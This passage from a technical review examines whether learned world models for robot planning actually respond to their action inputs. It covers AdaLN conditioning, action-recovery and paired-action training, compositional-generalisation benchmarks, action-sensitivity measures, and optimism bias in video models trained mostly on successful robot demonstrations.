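With adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN), the action directly affects every layer, whereas the influence of an action supplied only at the first layer has to persist through all the later ones. Terver and colleagues recommend AdaLN for both simulated navigation and manipulation with real robots.

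A common variant, zero-initialised AdaLN, starts training with γ and β at zero for every action. The untrained network therefore ignores the action, and training changes this only if using the action lowers the error. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses this variant in all six layers of its predictor, together with an extra training task that involves recovering the action.

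A network with a good connection to the action input may still ignore it. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA from 2026, feeds in the action through AdaLN and prevents collapse by pushing its encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM on Two-Room, a task in which an agent moves through a doorway between two rooms. For each of 512 starting histories, they changed only the final action and measured how far the prediction moved from the prediction for a zero action. LeWM's average responses to the different actions stayed close to zero and largely overlapped, so changing the action did not move its predictions in any consistent direction.

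Subramanian's predictor used the first design, with 64 numbers for the action and 128 for the image. Although a third of its input came from the action, its output hardly changed when the action did. Designers can make the action easier for a network to use, but the network will learn to use it only if doing so lowers the training error.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a training task that pushes a robot video model, which also uses AdaLN, to use the action. During training, a small auxiliary network takes the model's internal values as input and must predict how the robot's arms and grippers will move. It does not receive the action, so it can predict the movement reliably only if the action has affected those values. Chen and colleagues remove the auxiliary network after training.

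### Recovering the action from consecutive states

A more common approach is to train a network to run the problem backwards. An *inverse-dynamics model* receives two consecutive states and works out which action led from one to the other. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use this task to prevent collapse. With z for an encoding and Q for the inverse-dynamics model, training minimises

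‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖Q(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²,

where λ sets the importance of recovering the action. Both terms adjust the encoder.

The second term penalises the even-or-odd encoding of the cart. Left and right both turn an even position into an odd one, so Q cannot distinguish them. If left counts as −1, right as +1 and both are equally common, Q's best prediction is 0 and its average squared error is 1. An encoder that stores the position reduces the error to zero.

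Ivashkov and colleagues first tried the method on images of a single coloured dot that the action moves around. Without the second term, the encoder gave every position nearly the same encoding. With it, two directions in the 64-dimensional encoding accounted for nearly all the variation, and these matched the dot's two coordinates. When they added another dot that moved at random, the encoder left it out, because its position could not be predicted and did not help to recover the action.

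They then compared action recovery with LeWM's way of preventing collapse, using the same encoder and predictor design in four planning tasks. The two methods did about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks. On Cube, where a robot gripper has to move a cube, planning succeeded in 84% of attempts with action recovery and 59% with LeWM's method.

The value of λ needs tuning for each task, from 0.1 for Two-Room to 30 for Push-T. In another task, Reacher, planning was nearly random when λ was 0.1. Action recovery can also discard useful information. In Push-T, a linear readout explained 66% of the variation in the block's orientation with action recovery, compared with 93% with LeWM's method. This may be because the action moves the agent directly but turns the block only on contact.

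Q can also work without comparing zₜ with zₜ₊₁. On the track's original record, the position before each move determines the action, so Q could recover the action from zₜ alone. Delta-JEPA, the model of Zhang and colleagues, mostly prevents this by giving the decoder only the difference zₜ₊₁ − zₜ. This raised planning success from 76% to 89% in Push-T and from 96% to 100% in Two-Room, compared with a version that receives both encodings. The gains in two other tasks were about one percentage point or less. In the test with 512 fixed histories, Delta-JEPA's average responses to different actions were clearly separate.

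Neither method can make up for untried actions. Suppose an encoder for the track stores the exact position. The position changes by +1 after every recorded move to the right and −1 after every move to the left, so the action is easy to recover. The hard-wired predictor also fits the record without error, so both training terms are zero. Recovering the action makes the encoder preserve the action's effects, but it does not make the predictor use the action input.

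A related method trains one network both to predict video and to generate the robot's actions. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) finds that such a network predicts video better than one of the same design trained only to predict video from supplied actions. But a network that can generate the demonstrator's actions has the main component of a hard-wired model, so it needs testing on actions the demonstrator would not have taken.

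### Training on two actions from one state

The predictor has to respond to the action if training shows it two outcomes from the same state and requires it to predict the difference. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, restore a simulator to a recorded state and run both the recorded action a and an alternative a′. Their model, Fork-JEPA, has LeWM's encoder and predictor with an additional error term,

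‖(ẑₐ − ẑₐ′) − (zₐ − zₐ′)‖²,

where ẑ is a predicted encoding and z the encoding of what happened. On the track, moving right and left from 2 leads to 3 and 1, a difference of 2. A hard-wired model predicts a difference of 0, so its squared error is 4. An error that affects both predictions equally cancels out, so the term isolates the effect of the action. The ordinary prediction error on the recorded action keeps the two predictions from drifting together.

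To find where the action information was lost, Wu and colleagues tested whether a linear readout could recover the physical difference between the two outcomes, first from the encodings of the actual outcomes and then from the predicted encodings. In the table below, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than a constant guess.

| Task | LeWM, actual outcomes | LeWM, predictions | Fork-JEPA, actual outcomes | Fork-JEPA, predictions |
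|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 0.47 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Push-T | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Cube | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In Two-Room, LeWM's encoder preserves part of the action's effect, but its predictor loses that part. In the other two tasks, the readout recovers almost none of the effect even from the encodings of the actual outcomes, so the problem starts before the predictor. Fork-JEPA improves every score, but on Cube its predictions are still barely better than a constant guess.

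A model can score near zero and still use the action, because a linear readout can miss an effect that the encoding represents in another form. LeWM still reached 86% planning success in Two-Room, which would be hard to explain if its predictions did not depend on the action. Fork-JEPA reached 100%, but most of that gain came from another added task, reconstructing the previous encoding from the next one and the action. That task alone gave 100%, while the pairs of actions alone gave 88%. On Cube, success rose from 66% to 72% with the reconstruction task alone, to 76% with the pairs alone, and to 80% with both.

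Wu and colleagues attribute LeWM's weak response mainly to the data, since a log shows only one action per state. Their comparison suggests that the training method matters too. PLDM, an older JEPA trained partly to recover actions, scored 0.61 on the predicted effects in Two-Room without pairs and 0.70 with them. The log came from a noisy scripted controller, so it contained a good deal of information about the effects of actions, but LeWM's training did not use it.

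Pairs of actions helped more when the effects of actions were harder to infer from the log. In a navigation task with four hidden zones where the same action has different effects, LeWM succeeded in 35% of trips between zones. With 60% more data from the same controller, it succeeded in 38%. Adding 1,024 pairs instead raised this to 48% and took about 0.5% more interaction with the simulator.

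## Familiar states and actions in untried combinations

A lookup table has no entry for moving left from 2, but a neural network may be able to apply what it learned from left moves in other states, as the small network of Young and colleagues did with moves in a maze. Researchers call this ability to get new combinations of familiar parts right *compositional generalisation*.

Neural networks often lack the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image models' accuracy fell by 27–95% on combinations missing from their training data. Adding more images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but adding more varied combinations helped. Nam and colleagues' AnyGoal benchmark tests world models for the same ability.

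### The expert's habits and the gap

The benchmark describes each state by separate factors, such as the agent's position, the block's position and the block's angle. A fair test of recombination uses only familiar values of these factors and familiar actions, but much of the test takes place in the combinatorial gap, the set of combinations missing from the training data.

An expert pursuing a single goal takes few different actions in any one situation, so its data leave many combinations of familiar states and actions untried. A model can then fit the data by predicting what the expert does next, as the hard-wired model does. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) gives a reason to expect this especially in delicate tasks: the more success depends on precise actions, the less the expert can vary them. Radha and Goktas found that the training targets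 of a JEPA can have a similar effect, but the argument about experts applies to any kind of predictor.

If actions have different effects in the same state, a model that ignores the action cannot predict all of them correctly. But a wrong prediction for an untried combination of state and action doesn't prove that the model ignores the action, since it may take the action into account but get its effect wrong.

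### Four tasks and eight new goals

Nam and colleagues trained models on four standard tasks and tested them on eight variants with different goals. Each variant has the same physics as its base task.

| Base task | Variant in free space | Variants with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: go through a doorway to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | none |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block onto a target | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: place the block over the target, turned the opposite way; Anti-goal: push the block from the target to a corner |
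| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the target box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and move it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

The researchers ran three checks on each factor to make sure that the variants contained no unfamiliar parts. At least 99% of the values had to lie within the range of the training data. At least 95% had to be no farther from the training average than nearly all the training values were, after adjusting for the spread of the values, and at least 95% had to lie where training values were reasonably common. Every variant passed. The researchers then estimated how common the full combinations of state and action were in the training data. This estimate is rougher because a full combination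 has up to 33 numbers. A low value means that the combinations are rare, not that they never occur.

Cube-Diagonal is a harder test than these checks suggest. The gripper's angles and the cube's angles are each familiar, but gripping a cube by its edges is a new kind of contact. A model might learn all it can from the demonstrations about gripping flat faces and still get this wrong. A failure on Avoid-T is harder to justify because that task requires only ordinary movement across a floor.

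Five of the models work from images. LeWM and SMWM (the action-recovery model of Ivashkov and colleagues) are JEPAs that train their own encoders. DINO-WM keeps a pretrained encoder fixed, and DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three more models receive the true state from the simulator, so they cannot fail by misreading an image. One uses LeWM's predictor, which receives the action through AdaLN. Another appends the action to the state, as DINO-WM does, and the third is a small generative model based on DriftWorld.

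The benchmark measures prediction error and planning success. For planning, the goal is the state that a recorded test run reached 25 steps later. The planner tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the best 30, draws new sequences around them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It then carries out all 25 steps of its plan before planning again, and it has 50 steps to reach the goal.

### From Push-T to Avoid-T

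In the Push-T demonstrations, an agent far from the block usually moves towards it. In Avoid-T, the agent has to travel to a corner without touching the block. It has been in such positions and made such moves before, but it has rarely moved away from a distant block. A model that had learned the expert's habit would predict that the agent moves towards the block even when the supplied action would move it away.

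The table gives planning success on both tasks. The last column is the change in each model's prediction error over five steps, compared with its error on Push-T.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 85% | 27% | +42% |
| SMWM | 85% | 85% | +59% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 11% | +14% |
| DriftWorld | 43% | 0% | −29% |
| IRASim | 5% | 0% | −23% |
| True state, AdaLN | 93% | 100% | +19% |
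| True state, appended action | 92% | 99% | +28% |
| True state, generative | 89% | 99% | +32% |

Four of the five image models plan much worse or not at all on Avoid-T, although their prediction errors change little. SMWM has the largest increase in error but plans no worse. One likely reason is that the prediction error covers only the actions in the test run, whereas the planner compares thousands of other sequences and acts on the one that looks best.

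Nam and colleagues use LeWM's result to illustrate a model that learns shortcuts from the expert's behaviour. But the AdaLN model has the same type of predictor, trained on the same task, and it succeeds every time when given the true state. The expert's behaviour was therefore not enough to prevent such a predictor from learning how the agent moves. LeWM's failure seems to depend on its encodings as well. SMWM's success also suggests this, since SMWM differs from LeWM mainly in how training shapes the encodings. SMWM also receives one past frame instead of three, so it has less information for predicting where the expert was heading.

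### Free movement and contact

The three true-state models show how well the dynamics alone transfer. The table below gives each model's prediction error over five steps as a multiple of its error on the base task, so 1 means no change. The last column gives the AdaLN model's planning success on the base task, then on the variant.

| Variant | Contact | Error, AdaLN | Error, appended action | Error, generative | Planning, AdaLN |
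|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | no | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 100% → 100% |
| Avoid-T | no | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 93% → 100% |
| Avoid-Peg | no | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 74% → 92% |
| Cube-Hop | no | 14 | 30 | 0.06 | 30% → 95% |
| Stack-T | yes | 476 | 116 | 70 | 93% → 71% |
| Anti-goal | yes | 52 | 13 | 20 | 93% → 81% |
| Extract-Peg | yes | 54 | 20 | 3.6 | 74% → 17% |
| Cube-Diagonal | yes | 940 | 1,026 | 0.58 | 30% → 19% |

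With contact, ten of the twelve errors are between 13 and about 1,000 times as large as on the base task, and planning success falls for all three models on all four contact variants. In free space, most errors stay about the same or shrink, and planning works as well as before or better. Moving a gripper through the air is easier than moving a cube with it, so this improvement doesn't mean that the models became more accurate.

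Cube-Hop is the exception among the free-space variants. Over 25 steps, the AdaLN model's error is 32 times its base error, and the error of the model with the appended action is 181 times its own. Both base errors are very small, so these multiples correspond to mean squared errors of about 0.016 and 0.066. The generative model's error fell to about 0.046, a tenth of its base value. Planning success follows the same order, at 95% for the AdaLN model, 79% for the generative model and 58% for the one with the appended action. At least here, the absolute error predicts planning success better than the multiple does.

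The same arithmetic explains the generative model's odd value of 0.58 for Cube-Diagonal. Its error on ordinary Cube was already about 0.052, close to the 0.053 that the AdaLN model reached on Cube-Diagonal after a 940-fold increase. The generative model has a low multiple because it was poor at the base task. These comparisons assume that the models scale the state variables in the same way.

The difference between free space and contact makes sense physically. On an open floor, a move shifts the agent by about the same amount wherever the block is, so a model can reuse what it learned from one arrangement in another. When the agent touches the block, the result depends on the point of contact, the angle and the direction of the push, so a new combination may involve an interaction that the training data did not contain.

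### New images, and a case without them

Models that work from images can also fail before the predictor runs. An agent's position and a block's position may each be familiar, but if the image showing them together is new, the encoder can misplace them. This could explain part of the image models' failure on Avoid-T.

Two-Room largely avoids this difficulty, because only the agent's position changes and TR-Route stays within familiar positions. Over 25 steps, all eight models predicted TR-Route at least as well as the base task. The image models' errors fell by 6% (LeWM) to 99% (DriftWorld). Yet planning success dropped from 89% to 81% for LeWM, from 90% to 73% for DriftWorld and from 76% to 62% for IRASim. SMWM, DINO-WM and two of the true-state models stayed at 100%, and the third true-state model rose from 99% to 100%.

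Nam and colleagues suggest that a learned encoding may distort the distances between states, so that the planner misjudges how close it is to the goal. This explanation fits LeWM, but DriftWorld has no separate encoder, and the planner scores its predictions by comparing pixels. When a small agent doesn't overlap its goal position, its picture differs from the goal picture by about the same number of pixels whether the agent is near or far. That could mislead a planner, but the planner scored the base task the same way, so pixel scoring alone doesn't explain the drop.

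### Measuring the response to an action

To look for the expert's habits more directly, Nam and colleagues measured *action sensitivity*. They took a training state s with its recorded action a, replaced a with each action a′ from a fixed set A′, and averaged how far the model's output φ moved:

S(s) = (1/|A′|) · Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

For Two-Room and Push-T, the set is a grid of nine planar moves. An action in Insert-Peg is five motor commands, which have no simple layout in space, so the researchers chose nine actions, all similar to ones in the training data, that moved the hand to an evenly spaced grid of points. They measured φ inside LeWM's predictor, averaging over its layers.

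In all four base tasks, sensitivity was lower where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. In Push-T, this happened where the agent usually approaches the block, and in Two-Room, where it heads for the doorway. In Cube, the expert mostly moves the gripper vertically near the table, and sensitivity to other moves was lower there.

A low score does not always mean that a prediction is wrong. If A′ contains all three moves on the track, the true rule has a score of (|3 − 1| + |3 − 2| + |3 − 3|)/3 = 1 at position 2, where the recorded action is "right". At position 0 its score for the same action is 2/3, because left and stay lead to the same place at the end of the track. Walls and contact may have a similar effect in the benchmark's tasks. They are less likely to explain a low score in Push-T when the agent is far from the block, since its moves should have much the same effect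 anywhere on the open floor.

A high score also doesn't show that a prediction is right. A model that wrongly predicts that moving left takes the cart from 2 to 5, but is otherwise correct at that position, still scores 1. The hard-wired model scores 0 everywhere, so the measure does detect when a model completely ignores the action on the track.

We can check the direction of the response too if we know the true one. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, change an action slightly and compare the change in the model's prediction, Δ̂, with the change in the simulator, Δ. Their measure is

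AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖,

where AP stands for action perturbation. A perfect response gives 0. An action-blind model has Δ̂ = 0 and so gets exactly 1. Switching from right to left at position 2 changes the true outcome by −2, so the model that predicts 5 has Δ̂ = +2 and an AP of 2, which is worse than ignoring the action.

Gaggar and colleagues used this measure to compare training data for TD-MPC2, an existing world model. They retrained only the model's dynamics predictor, each time on 100,000 interactions. Predictors trained on expert runs had similar errors in predicting the state to those trained on expert runs with random noise added to the actions, but the noise improved the accuracy of the response to changed actions by about 16% on a pushing task and 48% on a peg task. Data spread evenly over the workspace gave the worst results on both measures, probably because 100,000 interactions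 were too few to cover it. The method needs a simulator that can restart from the same state. Gaggar and colleagues leave open how closely their measure is related to planning success.

### When a new combination needs no extrapolation

On the track, the rule "position plus move" correctly predicts eight of the ten missing combinations of a position with left or right, as copying the displacement did. It fails only where the cart would hit the end of the track. The record contains no such collision, so the track example is a small version of the pattern in AnyGoal.

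The rule assumes a lot. Suppose we assume only that the next position is a sum p(s) + q(a), with an unknown number for each position and each action. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) works out which missing combinations such a sum determines. If we link recorded combinations that share a position or an action, each linked group determines every combination of its own positions and actions, but none that pairs a position from one group with an action from another.

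The track's record forms two groups, positions 0 to 4 with right and positions 5 to 9 with left. Neither group has a missing combination within it, so the sum fills no empty cells. We can raise q(left) by any amount and lower p(5) to p(9) by the same amount without changing the fit. One such amount makes q(left) equal to q(right), and the model then ignores the difference between the two moves.

Recording one left move from 2 joins the groups. The sum now determines moving left from 1:

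f(1, left) = f(1, right) − f(2, right) + f(2, left) = 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

It determines the other missing left and right moves in the same way, again with errors only at the two ends. One recorded "stay" at any position then determines the result of "stay" at every position. With these two additions, 12 recorded transitions give correct predictions for 28 of the 30 pairs.

The saving grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with ten values each have 10^10 combinations, but a bound by Mahajan and colleagues implies that about 270 randomly chosen ones are enough, on average, to determine a sum completely. An expert's choices are far from random, so a much larger set of demonstrations could still leave the groups separate.

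An ordinary network may not use a sum even when the groups are linked. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with pictures of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, leaving out one of the four combinations at a time. Accuracy on the worst combination averaged 43% with standard training and 79% with a classifier built from separate terms for bird and background. Dong and Ma (2022) prove in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that sums can extrapolate to new combinations under suitable conditions on the data. They note that even two-layer networks lack this guarantee without further assumptions.

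The sum usually fails when objects are in contact, because the effect of a push then depends on how they are arranged. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) extends the guarantee to functions whose parts interact in limited ways, for example through products of two quantities. Nam and colleagues propose a different condition, *sparse dependence*, under which each part of the next state depends on only a few of the inputs. If the training data covered those few inputs together, predicting that part requires no extrapolation, even when the other inputs are combined in a new way.

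Ten carts on separate tracks have far too many joint combinations of positions and moves for a table. But each cart's next position depends only on its own position and move, so there are 30 cases to learn per cart. As few as 30 joint transitions could cover every case for all ten carts, because each transition includes one case for each cart. A model that had learned each cart's rule would then be right about every joint combination, including the vast majority that nobody had recorded.

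The formal result allows for small errors. If εₖ is the model's largest error for part k on the inputs in the training data, the error for the whole state is at most

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²).

If the error for each of ten carts is at most 0.1, the total error is at most 0.32. The rules may differ between conditions such as free movement, contact and grasping. But then the model has to identify which condition applies, and the data have to cover the relevant inputs in each one.

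*MoCoDA*, an earlier method by Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), shows how much this structure can help. In a navigation task, they trained models on paths that ran along two sides of a square and tested them on new combinations of the same positions and moves. An ordinary network's mean squared error rose from 0.0014 on familiar data to 0.0095 on the new combinations. The error of a network restricted to the inputs that mattered in each region rose from 0.0023 to 0.0033, so it was slightly worse on familiar data but much better on the new combinations.

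They also tried a robot task in which the recorded runs swept one of two boxes to the side of a table, while the new goal was to sweep both. One learning method trained on the record alone succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. Adding transitions generated by an ordinary network raised this to 26%, and using transitions from the restricted network instead raised it to 84%. In both tasks, the researchers told the restricted network which inputs mattered.

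A model that has to find the relevant inputs itself may choose the wrong ones. On the track, the change in position could depend only on the move or, as in the hard-wired model, only on the position. Both rules use a single input and fit the record. The record also includes every input value that either rule needs to predict the results of the ten missing left and right moves. Nam and colleagues therefore assume, for their result, that training has found the right rule for each part, and they describe how to achieve this from recorded runs as an open problem.

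## Robot models that predict success whatever the robot does

Records of robots handling objects consist mostly of successful attempts. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *World-VLA-Loop* that developers collect most of these records to train robots by imitation, for which they want successes. A world model trained on these records gets many examples of a gripper closing on a cup and the cup rising, but few or none of the cup slipping out.

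If the cart's task is to reach the middle of the track, every recorded episode succeeds. Suppose someone moves the cart left five times from position 2. The cart ends at 0, but the hard-wired model predicts 3, 4, 5, 4 and 5, so it predicts success. Researchers call this tendency to predict success for actions that fail *optimism bias*.

### Success as the default

A model can have this bias without ignoring the action completely. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that training on successes leads a video model to combine two factors:

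p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a),

where v is the predicted video, o is the first image and a is the sequence of actions. The prior depends only on the scene, and the residual adjusts it for the action. For example, suppose the scene favours success by 99 to 1, and a bad action favours failure by 20 to 1. The product still favours success by 99 to 20, so the model gives success a probability of 83%.

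When failures are rare in the record, training also does little to strengthen the residual, because ignoring the action adds little to the loss. If 2% of the attempts from a scene fail, a predictor that ignores the action can get its average loss down to 0.098 nats, compared with 0.693 nats if half of them fail.

### Six ways to make an action fail

MiraBench measures optimism bias in 12 configurations of video models, six of which take a robot's motor commands as input and six a written instruction. Yang and colleagues altered successful action sequences in six ways meant to cause failure: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, shaking on contact, a tilted wrist and an overshoot on approach. Each model then predicted a video from the first image and the altered action. Vision-language models, networks that answer questions about images, judged the videos. On a sample labelled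 by experts, their judgments matched the experts' labels more than 85% of the time.

The table below gives two of the resulting scores. *Task completion* is the share of normal actions for which the predicted video shows the task being completed. *Failure preservation* is the share of altered actions for which the video shows a failure. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

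| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | motor commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2B | motor commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14B | motor commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14B | motor commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2B | motor commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | motor commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
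| Wan 2.1, 14B | text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

DreamDojo learned from a large collection of videos of people. The GR1 versions had further training, or *post-training*, on successful runs of the humanoid robot GR-1. This made the 2B model much better at showing the robot do its job (task completion rose from 14 to 92) but worse at showing it fail (failure preservation fell from 48.7 to 23.1). The 14B model's failure preservation was already 12.8 before post-training and stayed there.

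In all three pairs of motor-command models that differ in size, the larger model scored lower on failure preservation. But nearly all the scores on this measure are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each is based on about 40 videos. If so, the 2B model dropped from 19 correct failures to 9, which is unlikely to be chance, but the two sizes of Cosmos-GR1 differed by only one video.

The text models score higher partly because their task is easier. Their instructions describe the failure in words, such as the robot gripping an apple with only 0.1 newton of force or letting go of it too early. A motor-command model has to infer from the numbers that the grip will be too weak. The 14B version of Cosmos-GR1 scored 30.8 with text and 15.4 with motor commands.

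The two columns of scores are also hard to compare. The 14B DreamDojo completes 18% of normal tasks, yet it supposedly predicts success for 87% of actions altered to fail, and these figures could not both be right under a single standard of success. The scores come from separate judges, and the failure test counts videos whose outcome still matches that of the normal action. A model whose videos hardly change with the action may therefore count as optimistic even if it rarely shows a clear success.

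### Altered actions that succeed anyway

Yang and colleagues designed each alteration to prevent success under correct physics and counted every predicted success as an error. They did not execute the altered actions. Xu and colleagues later used the same six kinds of alteration on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, and executed every altered sequence. They tried each kind 280 times, at five strengths.

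| Alteration | Change to the motor commands in MiraBench | Failures in 280 executions on LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | hand commands halved from 40% of the way through | 122 |
| Early release | hand commands cut to 2% while carrying | 140 |
| Slip while carrying | hand runs ahead of the arm by a quarter of the sequence | 12 |
| Shaking on contact | three cycles of oscillation added to the arms | 74 |
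| Tilted wrist | wrist joints turned by 0.8 radians (46 degrees) | 103 |
| Overshoot | arm commands enlarged by 30% on approach | 33 |

Only 484 of the 1,680 altered sequences failed, and even among those with the strongest alterations, 158 of 336 failed. The two experiments used different robots and different sizes of alteration, so these rates do not apply directly to MiraBench. But they make it likely that some of the predictions MiraBench counts as optimistic were correct.

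### Training on executed alterations

Xu and colleagues also use these alterations to repair already-released models. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration, keeps its actions up to a chosen moment and alters the rest. The researchers execute the altered sequence from the same start and record whether it succeeds. They then continue training the released model on its original data and the new runs, both failed and successful, without changing its design or training objective.

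They tested this on Cosmos Policy, a network that proposes actions for a robot, predicts future images and gives each predicted future a *value* that reflects how likely the task is to succeed. One released version, for a two-armed robot, hardly responded to its action input. Freezing the robot's actions, reversing their order or opening both grippers changed the predicted value by less than 0.01.

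For LIBERO-Goal, the researchers added 242 failed and 580 successful altered runs to the 2,000 original ones, 300 of them failures. A comparison model was trained for the same number of further steps on the original data alone. The test used the 484 failures and 1,196 successes from the executions above, none of which were in the training data.

They report three main measures:

- *Value optimism* is the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5.
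- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful sequences with a value of 0.5 or less.
- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Unlike the other two metrics, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The table shows the change from the comparison model to the repaired one on four sets of LIBERO tasks. The altered runs used for training came only from LIBERO-Goal.

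| Task set | Value optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

Before the repair, the values on LIBERO-Goal were no better than guesses at telling success from failure. Afterwards they predicted the outcome better than chance, and some of the improvement carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object. However, the 30.2% figure is from the best of four training runs. The others ranged from 37.6% to 43.0%, and the average of all four was 37.9%.

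The model could have raised its AUROC just by learning that an early release is riskier than an overshoot. To check this, Xu and colleagues compared successes and failures only within the same kind and strength of alteration. The average AUROC still rose, from 0.537 to 0.714, so the repaired model can often distinguish a success from a failure when both sequences were altered in similar ways.

The improvement was uneven. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip, from 0.57 to 0.78 for an early release and from 0.41 to 0.72 for a tilted wrist, but stayed near 0.5 for shaking. Tilted-wrist sequences also account for about 59 of the 84 additional false alarms. The model predicted failure for 35% of the successful tilted sequences before the repair and 68% after it. It seems to have learned partly that a tilted wrist means failure, although most of the tilted attempts succeeded.

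Familiar scenes may also have helped, since most of the test demonstrations appear unaltered in the original training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures come from demonstrations outside that data. Optimism on those 53 failures fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, but they derive from only three demonstrations.

### Low optimism without discrimination

On LIBERO-10, the model gives nearly every sequence a low value, including more than 99% of the successful ones, and its AUROC is close to 0.5. The low values keep its optimism at only 2.5% both before and after the repair, which would make it the most reliable model in the table if optimism were the only measure.

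The way training defines the value may contribute to this. The target for a successful run is multiplied by 0.99 for each remaining step. If each motor command counts as a step, the target stays below 0.5 until the last 69 steps. LIBERO-10 has longer tasks than the other sets, so a low value could simply mean that many steps remain. But changing the threshold would not help, because the model's values hardly differ between success and failure.

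Training can also lower a model's optimism by making it undervalue successful actions. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model had an optimism of 10.3% on the failures in its training data, better than the 16.9% of the properly repaired model. But its average value for successful actions in that data was only 0.147. On the test data, its average value was 0.103 higher for successes than for failures, compared with a difference of 0.282 for the properly repaired model. Executing the altered actions therefore matters, because many of them succeed.

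### Altered demonstrations and ordinary failures

A simpler repair would be to run the robot's own policy and add its failures to the training data. This can take a long time if the policy is good, because it rarely fails. Xu and colleagues ran 8,000 simulated episodes on LIBERO-Goal and got 238 failures, more than 60% of them on two of the ten tasks.

They then compared 140 of these policy failures with 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number for each task in both sets. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful altered runs, for 7,500 steps each. The *value gap* in the table below is the average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones.

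| Added failures | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Value gap | Value optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| Policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| Altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

Policy failures lowered the values of successful and failing actions by similar amounts, which reduced optimism but barely improved the model's ability to distinguish them. Failures from altered demonstrations mainly lowered the values of failing actions.

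This is to be expected if the matched pairs of Proposition 2 are useful in practice. An altered run and its demonstration have the same actions up to the alteration and then different outcomes, so the scene alone cannot explain the difference. Only about half of the policy failures had a recorded success from the same start, and even those failures differed from the success in their first action.

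But the comparison favours the model trained on altered demonstrations, because the test failures came from the same six kinds of alteration it had trained on. The model trained with policy failures also saw 580 altered runs, all of them successful, so its data suggested that such alterations are harmless. Xu and colleagues say that the result does not show policy failures to be ineffective in general.

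Liu and colleagues had more success using failures produced by policies. They found that Cosmos-Predict 2, a video model, often showed a robot grasping an object when the recorded actions had narrowly missed it. They therefore trained it on about 50 near misses and 50 successes per task. The near misses on LIBERO came from running a policy, and on a physical robot some also came from people steering it by remote control. They also added a part to the network that predicts whether the task has succeeded.

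With this training, the outcome in the predicted video matched the true outcome in 92% and 90% of cases on two LIBERO tasks, and in 90% on a physical robot. Without the near misses, the outcomes matched in 60%, 66% and 54% of cases. Each percentage comes from 50 test cases. If about half of those cases were successes, a model that always predicted success would have scored around 50%. Removing the near misses also removed about half of the task's training data, so part of the drop may come from having less data rather than from the lack of failures.

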